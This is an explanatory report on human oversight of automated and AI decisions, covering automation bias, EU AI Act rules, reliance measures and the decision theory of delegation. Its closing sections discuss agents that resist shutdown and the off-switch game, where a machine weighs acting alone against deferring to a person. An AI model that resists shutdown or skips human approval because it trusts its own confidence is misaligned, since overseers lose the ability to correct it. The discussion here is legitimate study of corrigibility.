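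Showing people the model's answers reduced the benefit. It raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. On these doubtful questions, people who saw a wrong answer from the model adopted it more than half the time.

Agents are harder to review because they may take many steps before anyone sees a result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. With the usual display of the agent's steps, people missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that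 36 people supervising a coding agent were also confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They missed these defects because they ran generic checks instead of tests designed to reveal what was wrong.

The same paper cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review 39.2% of the time and the other 29.6%. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much review a system needs.

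*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for relying heavily on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A programmer who knows her company's code may notice errors that a participant in a short experiment would miss, but she may also have less time to look for them.

### Laws that require human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

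- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate.

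Having two people check a match helps most if they make different mistakes. If each would accept 30% of false face matches and their errors were unrelated, only 9% would get past both. If both mistook the same similar-looking faces for matches, 30% would still get through.

These duties do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amending law in July 2026 postponed them, partly because technical standards were late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). High-risk systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers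 systems meant for public authorities.

Making people aware of automation bias will probably help only a little, judging by Skitka's attempt to train students to avoid it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also note that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for the problem between the provider that supplies a system and the deployer that uses it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer has to finish in an hour.

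### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use. Officials can say that a person makes the final decision instead of having to show that the algorithm works.

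The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an agency might escape the restriction by having an employee click "approve". In guidance that Green cites, European and British data protection authorities warn that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated.

But a reviewer who agrees with a program at a high rate may still be checking its decisions, just as Claude Code's users may still be looking at the actions they approve at a high rate. An ideal reviewer of a 99%-accurate program would agree with it 99% of the time. If a rule made her overturn 50 of every 1,000 decisions, at most ten of those would be errors. She would have to reverse at least 40 correct decisions, and accuracy would fall to 96% or less. For yes-or-no decisions, a better test than her agreement rate is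 whether more than half of her overrides are right.

Courts have relied on human discretion too. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. Green objects that if the estimate can't change any sentence, judges have no reason to look at it, and if it can, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair.

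Green also cites evidence that US judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. It is hard to tell how many of these overrides are mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The racial difference is more telling, because caution about risk can't easily explain it.

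Green goes too far in suggesting that officials should improve or stop using an algorithm if they don't trust it without frequent overrides. The AI that classified birds was wrong more than a quarter of the time, yet people did much better with it than without it. In a study Green mentions, child-welfare screening staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green's argument is strongest when the machine is more accurate than its reviewer, or when people object to the machine for reasons other than its errors. For example, if a city's residents object to police tracking them by face recognition, having an officer carefully confirm each match does not address their objection.

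Green would still allow agencies to combine algorithms with human oversight where the combination works. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to publish its reasons, provide evidence that people can oversee the system in the way it proposes, and win approval through a public process. It could test the arrangement with lay people first and then with its own staff. This would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones, but the agency would learn, before the system affected anyone's benefits or freedom, whether reviewers correct more decisions than they make worse.

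### Blame without control

When an automated system causes harm, people often blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though they may have had little control over what the system did.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The automatic safety system switched on emergency pumps, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut them off. In terms of the formula, they spoiled a correct decision by the machine. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instruments they relied on were misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with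 the filters where the accident began. Newspapers mostly reported human error, meaning the operators' error and not the designers' or managers'.

According to Elish, aviation rules have a similar effect. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. They also treat an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. So after a crash like that of Air France 447, the pilots are the only part of the system that can officially be judged to have failed.

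Elish also discusses the Uber crash in Tempe. The operator had more control than the crew at Three Mile Island, because she could have watched the road instead of her phone. But she had no say in Uber's decision to switch off the car's automatic braking, and within days the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault.

Operators don't always get blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Its technicians could not have known, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the public heard of the accidents, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that misplaced blame is more likely right after a dramatic accident, before anyone has investigated the causes.

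Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet he had also said that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. The officers should have looked for other evidence, but the chief and the companies were responsible for giving them such an unreliable tool.

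Unfair blame could make review less accurate too. A judge who follows a program's advice to release a defendant may face public anger if the defendant commits a crime, but no one will find out if she detains someone who would have harmed nobody. This gives her a reason to override good advice, and the bank's loan officer has a similar reason to refuse loans that the program correctly approved.

### What review can offer besides accuracy

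A person who thinks a machine has treated her unfairly may want to appeal to a human. Appeals avoid much of the problem with reviewing every decision, because the people affected pick out the doubtful cases and can supply facts that the machine lacked.

Suppose a program decides 10,000 benefit claims and wrongly refuses 100 people. Fifty of them appeal, along with 99 people whose claims it decided correctly, so about a third of the 149 appeals involve a real error. An official who corrects half of these errors can wrongly overturn up to 25% of the correct decisions among the appeals and still improve the results. If she reviewed all 10,000 claims and again corrected half of the errors, she could wrongly overturn only 0.5% of the correct decisions.

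But she would still correct only 25 of the 100 wrong refusals. Green points out that many people don't know they can appeal or can't afford to, and that a decision may already have harmed them by the time someone reverses it. People who benefit from a mistake also have no reason to report it. An agency that relies on appeals therefore has to make them easy and quick, and needs another way to find errors in people's favour.

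Review can also make someone accountable for a decision, meaning she has to explain it and correct it if it was wrong. This works only if she has the time, information and authority to decide differently. An official who approves hundreds of cases a day can't honestly give reasons for each one. The managers who chose the system and set her workload can explain those choices, so they should answer for them.

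Reviewers can record the system's faults without having the power to override it. An agency could take a random sample of 1,000 decisions and ask a reviewer to decide each case without seeing the machine's answer, which might sway her. If the machine is 99% accurate, the sample contains about ten errors. A reviewer who catches half of them and wrongly disagrees with 2% of the correct decisions will flag about 25 cases, including five real errors. Replacing the machine's answers with hers would make the decisions worse, but if a second person investigates the 25 cases, the agency finds five errors that it can trace and fix.

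Green recommends that agencies also track overrides, for instance to see whether officials overrule an algorithm more often for one racial group than another. Agencies could use these records to find faults in the reviewers as well as in the algorithm.

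## How can trust be matched to how reliable a system is?

An agency that investigates a sample of a machine's decisions can learn how often the machine is wrong, and in what kinds of case. This helps only if the machine's users adjust their trust to match, questioning its decisions in the kinds of case where it tends to fail and accepting them otherwise.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust in automation into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

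Suppose a hotel manager uses a program to translate letters to and from guests. She may trust it because its past translations caused no confusion (performance). She may know that it learned from millions of translated documents, so it should handle ordinary sentences in common languages (process). She may know that its developers designed it for everyday letters, so she has little reason to trust it with an employment contract (purpose).

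Lee and See cite research on personal relationships which found that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable behaviour. The same could apply to the translation program. If the manager knows only its record, one embarrassing mistake may end her trust, but if she also knows that it struggles with idioms, she can keep using it and watch for them.

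Trust can fail to match a system's reliability in several ways. Suppose the program translates 98% of French letters acceptably but only 70% of Finnish ones, and three managers each receive as many French letters as Finnish ones.

| | French | Finnish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's success rate | 98% | 70% | 84% |
| Anna expects | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Ben expects | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Carla expects | 86% | 82% | 84% |

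Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. Anna trusts the program too much overall, so her calibration is poor. Ben's trust is exactly right on average, but it lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because he doesn't distinguish between the program's functions. Carla knows that the program is worse at Finnish, but her trust has poor resolution, meaning that it changes only a little in response to a large difference in capability. Ben and Carla will probably both check too many French letters and too few Finnish ones.

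Trust can also be specific to a period of time. If an update makes the French translations worse, a manager who bases trust on the program's recent work will notice sooner than one who relies on its record over several years.

Being suspicious by nature doesn't seem to help. Lee and See cite research in which people inclined to trust others were no more gullible than the rest and were better at predicting who would be trustworthy. They also cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on the complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the failures of a constantly reliable system, while low scorers caught 18.7%. But high scorers did worse in the 2001 experiment that Gawron describes, so an employer shouldn't use the questionnaire to choose supervisors.

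### Measuring appropriate reliance

To measure whether people rely on an AI when they should, researchers usually ask a person for an answer, show her the AI's advice and let her answer again. The table gives invented counts for a clerk who judges whether 200 insurance claims are genuine.

| Clerk's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | What she does next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
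| Right | Right | 130 | Keeps her answer | 130 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer in 12, switches in 8 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches in 30, keeps her answer in 10 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

When her first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on her own judgement, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use only the cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. They define two rates:

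rate of rightly switching = times she switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times she was wrong and the AI was right = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

rate of rightly staying = times she kept her right answer ÷ times she was right and the AI was wrong = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

The clerk ends up right in 172 cases, compared with 150 on her own and 170 for the AI alone.

A simpler measure is how often her final answer agrees with the AI's, which is 178 times out of 200, or 89%, but this includes 140 cases in which she had given the same answer before seeing the advice. Suppose a colleague gives the same first answers, then switches to the AI's answer in 18 of the 20 disagreements where the AI is wrong and in only 20 of the 40 where it is right. He also agrees with the AI 178 times, but his final answer is right in only 152 cases.

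*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two rates by dividing how often a person switches when the AI is right by how often she switches when it is wrong. The clerk scores 75 ÷ 40, or about 1.9, and her colleague 50 ÷ 90, or about 0.6. Someone who always followed the AI would score 1, so by this measure the colleague is worse at telling good advice from bad than someone who accepts all of it without thinking.

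*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) objects to defining appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong, because a person doesn't know which it is when she decides. If an AI is right 95% of the time and she can't tell which answers are wrong, she does best to always follow it, yet that definition counts her as failing every time the AI is wrong. The framework instead compares her with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It measures separately what she loses by following the AI too often or too rarely and what she loses by failing to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. These losses call for different remedies, since someone who misjudges the AI's overall accuracy may only need to see its record, while someone who can't tell good advice from bad needs more information about each case.

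Asking people for a first answer may also change their behaviour, because it makes them think before they see the advice. The rates in these experiments could therefore be better than in an office where the advice is on the screen from the start.

Questionnaires about trust are a weak substitute for measuring how often people follow an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice, but the correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

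### Explanations

Many designers hoped that people would spot bad advice if the AI explained itself. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies in favour of explanations had used AIs much more accurate than the people they advised. Explanations made people more accurate in those studies, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

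Their participants, about 100 in each condition, judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation for a review was usually a highlighted phrase, and for a logic question it was a short argument.

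People judging beer reviews on their own were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw which words had led to its answer. Adding an explanation of any kind did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when a researcher had prepared the explanation by hand.

On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. On book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

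People readily accept explanations. Among those who judged beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it came with the best hand-made explanations, compared with 57% when it came with only the AI's confidence. The main drawbacks are that explanations take time to read and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Explanations can also raise one of Schemmer's two rates while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples rightly switched to the AI's answer more often than people whose explanations only listed features of the case. But they rightly stayed with their own answer less often than people who saw no explanation.

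*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports similar results. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gain therefore came from people following the AI more, and a message about the AI's accuracy might have achieved as much.

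Evidence that people can check may work better, as Kim and colleagues found when a language model gave its sources. But people have to be doubtful enough to check it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

### Making people think first

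Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses make doctors reconsider a quick diagnosis. They tested it on 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour.

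A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. In the ordinary versions, people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. The three forcing versions made them click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then revise it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
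|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, meals it got wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people without an AI. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so answering first was not clearly better than waiting.

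However, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the averages imply that people were right on about 72% of the other meals with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. The experiment can't establish that this five-point loss is real. If it is, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Many real systems are wrong less often than that, but forcing could still be worthwhile for them if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

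Participants found the forcing versions more complex than the ordinary ones. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for how much they would like to use them, but those differences were not significant. People who liked or trusted the system more did worse on the meals it got wrong, which is more worrying for a company that chooses designs by user ratings.

The benefit also varied between people. For the complete answer, including the best replacement, forcing helped significantly only among people who enjoy mental effort. On meals the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to 6% for the others.

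### Confidence scores in a trivia tournament

People can read an AI's confidence score in a moment and use it to decide which answers to check. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers the AI gives with 80% confidence are right, and people can save their effort for the doubtful ones. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. But everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scores contributed. The researchers also had to correct the scores for reviews, because the model's original scores were badly calibrated.

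Comparing scores from different models is harder. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players competing in nine teams alongside 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models. Players knew the agents only by nicknames and had to learn their strengths by watching them.

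In one part of each game, the team's two agents could answer without asking anyone, so the team was delegating. A wrong answer could lose the team points and its chance at the question. Players could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting gained points for eight of the nine teams, and that the teams captured 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. But they muted too late in 73% of cases, after the agent had already had a chance to do damage, and when they muted too early, they were almost ten questions early on average.

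In the other part, the players agreed on an answer, saw both agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then answered again. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent. Teams missed a right answer from an agent in only 3.9% of the relevant cases, and gave up a right answer of their own in 1.7%.

Those low rates make the players' judgement look better than it was. They were unsure of most of their wrong first answers, and a guess is easy to abandon. They missed the right answer 1.1% of the time when they were unsure, but 16.9% of the time when they were confident. Similarly, at least one agent usually agreed with a team's right answer. In the 62 cases where neither did, the team gave up its right answer 12.9% of the time.

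Agreement was most harmful when one agent repeated the team's mistake and the other gave the right answer. This happened only 31 times, but teams kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of those cases, which accounts for about half of all the right answers they missed. An organisation that adds a second AI as a check should therefore expect people to listen to whichever AI agrees with them.

The confidence scores were little help in settling such disagreements. On one question, one agent wrongly answered "carbon" with 93% confidence while the other correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%. When teams chose between answers by confidence, they were right 54.5% of the time by one count and 52.3% by another. The first figure is based on only about 11 decisions, so it is weak evidence that the scores were useless. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question seemed more helpful, and teams that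 saw them abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. But Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so the agents may have given better explanations on easier questions.

### Training with failures and planted errors

Skitka's experiments showed that telling people a system can fail does little, but letting them see it fail may do more. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers measured how much of the relevant information people looked at before accepting a diagnosis, which the 1993 flight simulation had not measured. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

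This kind of training takes time and requires realistic failures to practise on. The 747 pilots who had practised with a few familiar instrument faults did no better on other faults. Training could also put people off a good system, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants often abandoned a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes. A trainer can reduce that risk by showing failures alongside the system's overall record and explaining when it tends to fail.

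The effect of training may fade when people return to a system that hardly ever goes wrong. Airports deal with this by testing screeners during ordinary work, using software that inserts images of guns or knives into X-rays of passengers' harmless bags. Screeners learn that an image was a test once they respond to it or miss it, and their employers can track how many they catch.

The clerk who approves payments could benefit too. Her program gets 20 of every 10,000 payments wrong, and her $1 checks stopped being worthwhile when boredom made her catch only 40% of those mistakes. If her manager adds 100 false payments to every 10,000 real ones, about one payment in 84 will be wrong instead of one in 500. If this makes her alert enough to catch 80% of the real mistakes again, each check of a real payment will save $1.60 on average. The extra checks cost only about a cent per real payment, so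 checking will again save more than it costs.

Planted errors also let the manager measure how many mistakes she catches. With only real payments, he would never hear about many of the mistakes she missed. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they all involve wrong amounts, he learns little about whether she would notice a fraudulent supplier. He also has to remove any false payments that she approves.

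Staff may resent secret tests, particularly if managers use the scores to punish them. They are more likely to accept tests if they know in advance and get useful feedback. They should also learn which errors were planted. Otherwise the clerk will think the program is wrong six times as often as it is, and she may start rejecting good payments.

### Failures too rare to learn from

People can learn when to trust an AI if they see it make enough mistakes. In the trivia tournament, the agents were wrong about 40% of the time, and players found out soon afterwards. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at the start and 75.0% later.

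Someone who uses a far more reliable system gets much less practice. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, and a doctor uses it for 20 decisions a day, 250 days a year. She will encounter a mistake about once every two years, and she may not recognise it. To learn that the system fails mainly on patients with a rare blood disorder, for example, she would need to see several mistakes and notice what they had in common, which could take most of her career. By then the developer would have replaced the system many times. Her trust might be well calibrated on average but have almost no specificity.

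Users can learn faster by pooling their experience. If 10,000 doctors each made the same number of decisions, the AI would make about 5,000 mistakes a year in total, enough to reveal a pattern. Somebody would have to collect reports from the doctors and send warnings back, as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System does for aviation incidents. This still depends on people noticing mistakes, which they do less often when mistakes are rare. Hospitals could find some of the mistakes people miss by checking the AI's decisions against what later happened to patients.

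The remedies become harder to justify. A 30-second delay would take up about 42 hours of each doctor's time a year to help her catch one mistake every two years, and she might still miss it. A hospital could use the delay only when a mistake could kill or the AI's confidence score was low, but this would do nothing about mistakes with high confidence scores in routine cases. Trainers and managers also have few real failures to base practice cases on, and a doctor who has learned to spot invented mistakes may not recognise a real one.

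Because users see so few failures, they have to base more of their trust on process and purpose. The doctor might learn that the developers trained the AI on very few patients with the blood disorder, and so check those cases herself even though she has never seen the AI fail on one.

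## When is it rational to hand over a decision?

A doctor whose AI makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions can't learn much about its faults from experience, but she still has to decide whether to let it treat patients without her. Decision theorists, who study how a rational person chooses under uncertainty, can work out what she would have to believe about the AI for delegation to make sense, though they can't tell her how good it is.

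Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that someone deciding whether to delegate to an AI should weigh its alignment, its accuracy (here, how close its beliefs are to the truth) and its reach (which options and problems it can access). Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, many people leave their investments to an adviser who charges more than they would like, because the adviser knows more than they do.

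The theory assumes that the person and the AI both choose whatever has the highest expected value, given their beliefs and aims. Neither people nor current AI systems reliably do this, so Herrmann and colleagues offer their results as a benchmark.

### An app that is never certain

Their simplest example has two possible states of the world and an agent that shares the person's aims. For instance, suppose one of two bridges is closed, and a driver thinks each is equally likely to be the closed one. Taking the open bridge is worth 1 to her and taking the closed one is worth −1, so if she chooses for herself, her expected payoff is 0.

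Her navigation app has better information. It assigns an 80% chance to the north bridge being open when that bridge is open, and a 90% chance to the south bridge being open when that one is. It picks the bridge with the higher expected value.

| Open bridge | App's value for north | App's value for south | App picks | Driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 | −0.6 | North | +1 |
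| South | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | +0.8 | South | +1 |

Delegating always earns her 1, even though the app is never certain which bridge is open. In both states the app's beliefs are closer to the truth than hers, so she would do at least as well by delegating any other decision that depended only on which bridge was open as by deciding herself.

### Delegating every decision

Few systems are better informed than their users about everything. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out what a person would have to believe about an expert to prefer the expert's judgement in every possible decision. Herrmann and colleagues call this condition total trust. Whenever she learns that the expert's estimate of some quantity X is at least t, she must also expect X to be at least t:

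E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t, for every X and every t

E stands for her own expectation. Dorst and colleagues prove that she meets the condition exactly when she always expects the expert's estimates to be more accurate than her own. She doesn't have to adopt the expert's exact estimates, and the expert doesn't have to be sure of being reliable.

A single known exception is enough to break it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. Suppose that a model is right only 80% of the time when it claims to be more than 90% sure, and that an action gains 1 if the model is right and loses 9 if it is wrong. The model will act whenever it is more than 90% sure, and each time it acts its user will lose 1 on average:

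0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

She would do better by refusing every time. If a mistake lost her only 1, the same judgements would gain her an average of 0.6 each, so she could reasonably let the model make low-stakes decisions and make the high-stakes ones herself.

So far the app has shared the driver's aims. Herrmann and colleagues show that if its aims may differ, delegating everything also requires near-perfect alignment. For any two options, if the driver would prefer one after learning exactly what the app believed and wanted, the app would have to prefer it too. Otherwise she might face a choice between two options on which they disagreed, and lose by delegating it.

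If she knew that an AI was perfectly accurate and aligned, it would meet both conditions, and on expected payoffs alone she should let it decide anything. No existing system comes close, which is a good reason to be wary of proposals to automate all decisions on the grounds that an AI does well on most of them.

### Delegating one kind of decision

The requirements are much weaker for some decisions, where the system only has to help the user more than its bias harms her. Suppose a navigation app always adds a two-minute detour past a petrol station that pays the app's owner a fee. In rush-hour traffic, the app's information saves a driver ten minutes before the detour is counted, so she should follow it and save eight. At night, when the roads are empty and the information doesn't help her, she should choose her own route.

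A person can also gain by delegating to someone whose judgements she would disagree with. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a bettor thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. She will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. A forecaster will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She believes he is far too cautious, and that it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%.

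Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting him decide as by deciding without his forecast. At 50 cents, he buys the bet only when it is going to rain, which earns her 25 cents on average, while on her own she would break even. At 90 cents, he always refuses. If she had heard him say 60%, which he says only when it is going to rain, she would have bought the bet and made a certain 10 cents.

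She would therefore do best to hear the forecast and then decide for herself. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) similarly recommends that people weigh an expert AI system's output alongside their other evidence instead of deferring to it blindly. In theory, someone who weighs the evidence perfectly can never do worse than by delegating. But the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues weighed an AI's estimates so badly that, on average, they gained nothing from them. Someone who combines evidence as they did may be better off delegating, especially if she has little time.

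Access to better options can be as good a reason to delegate as better judgement. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes containing unknown gains or losses, and Bob has access to the same three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and aims, and each opens a box only if its average value isn't negative. Alice would earn 0.67 per box on average and Bob would earn 1.90, so she should delegate to him even if he charged her 1 per box.

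Delegation can also be worse when an AI has options that its user lacks. It might be able to manipulate people in ways she can't, or enter high-stakes automated negotiations she would never have faced. Even if it decided well in each of these situations, she might have been better off avoiding them.

In one example, Herrmann and colleagues wrongly conclude that Alice should pay Bob $50 to decide whether to open a box. The box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely, and Bob learns one amount that is not in it before he decides. If Alice had his information, she would open the box only when it ruled out the −$400. That happens a quarter of the time, and the box is then worth about $117 on average, so the information is worth at most about $29, less than Bob's fee. The paper's scoring rule counts each missed prize as a loss, which probably explains the error. An organisation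 could make the same mistake if it counted all the gains a cautious employee missed but not what the AI cost.

### When should a machine leave the decision to a person?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines delegation from the machine's side, asking when a machine that could act alone would let a person stop it.

A machine with a fixed goal may have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could no longer achieve the goal. *The Shutdown Problem* presents proofs that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose giving the machine the aim of serving a person while leaving it uncertain about what she wants. It can then infer from her decision to switch it off that its plan was bad.

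In their game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her answer. Suppose that the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the machine waits, and she always approves good actions and rejects bad ones, she gets 10 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 6. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

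0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The machine does better to wait for the person's decision than to act at once, as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the machine should wait only if her error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a faultless person | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
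|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When a machine's decision is certain to be right, letting a person overrule it can't improve the outcome, and may make it worse if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also point out that a machine perfectly aligned with what a person wants may still be inaccurate because it lacks a fact she knows. It could then choose something she can see would be disastrous, so she still needs the off switch.

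The calculation uses the machine's own confidence, which may be misplaced. Suppose it is 99% sure in cases where it is right only 60% of the time. It will act without waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time, although waiting would be worth 5.5 and acting is worth only 2. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no information about what people want and couldn't do anything useful for them.

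### When the incentive to defer disappears

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the result depends on implausibly strong assumptions. An AI designed to be careful about worst cases might prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. An AI might also doubt that it would draw the right conclusion from the answer. Neth adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value.

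Even an AI that met all these assumptions might misunderstand the user's answer. In Neth's example, an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant's estimate of the hotel's value to her ranges from −10 to 90, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mistook a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, it would do better to book without asking.

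People may also know less than the machine does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI knows which version the code it has obtained is written for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

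| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
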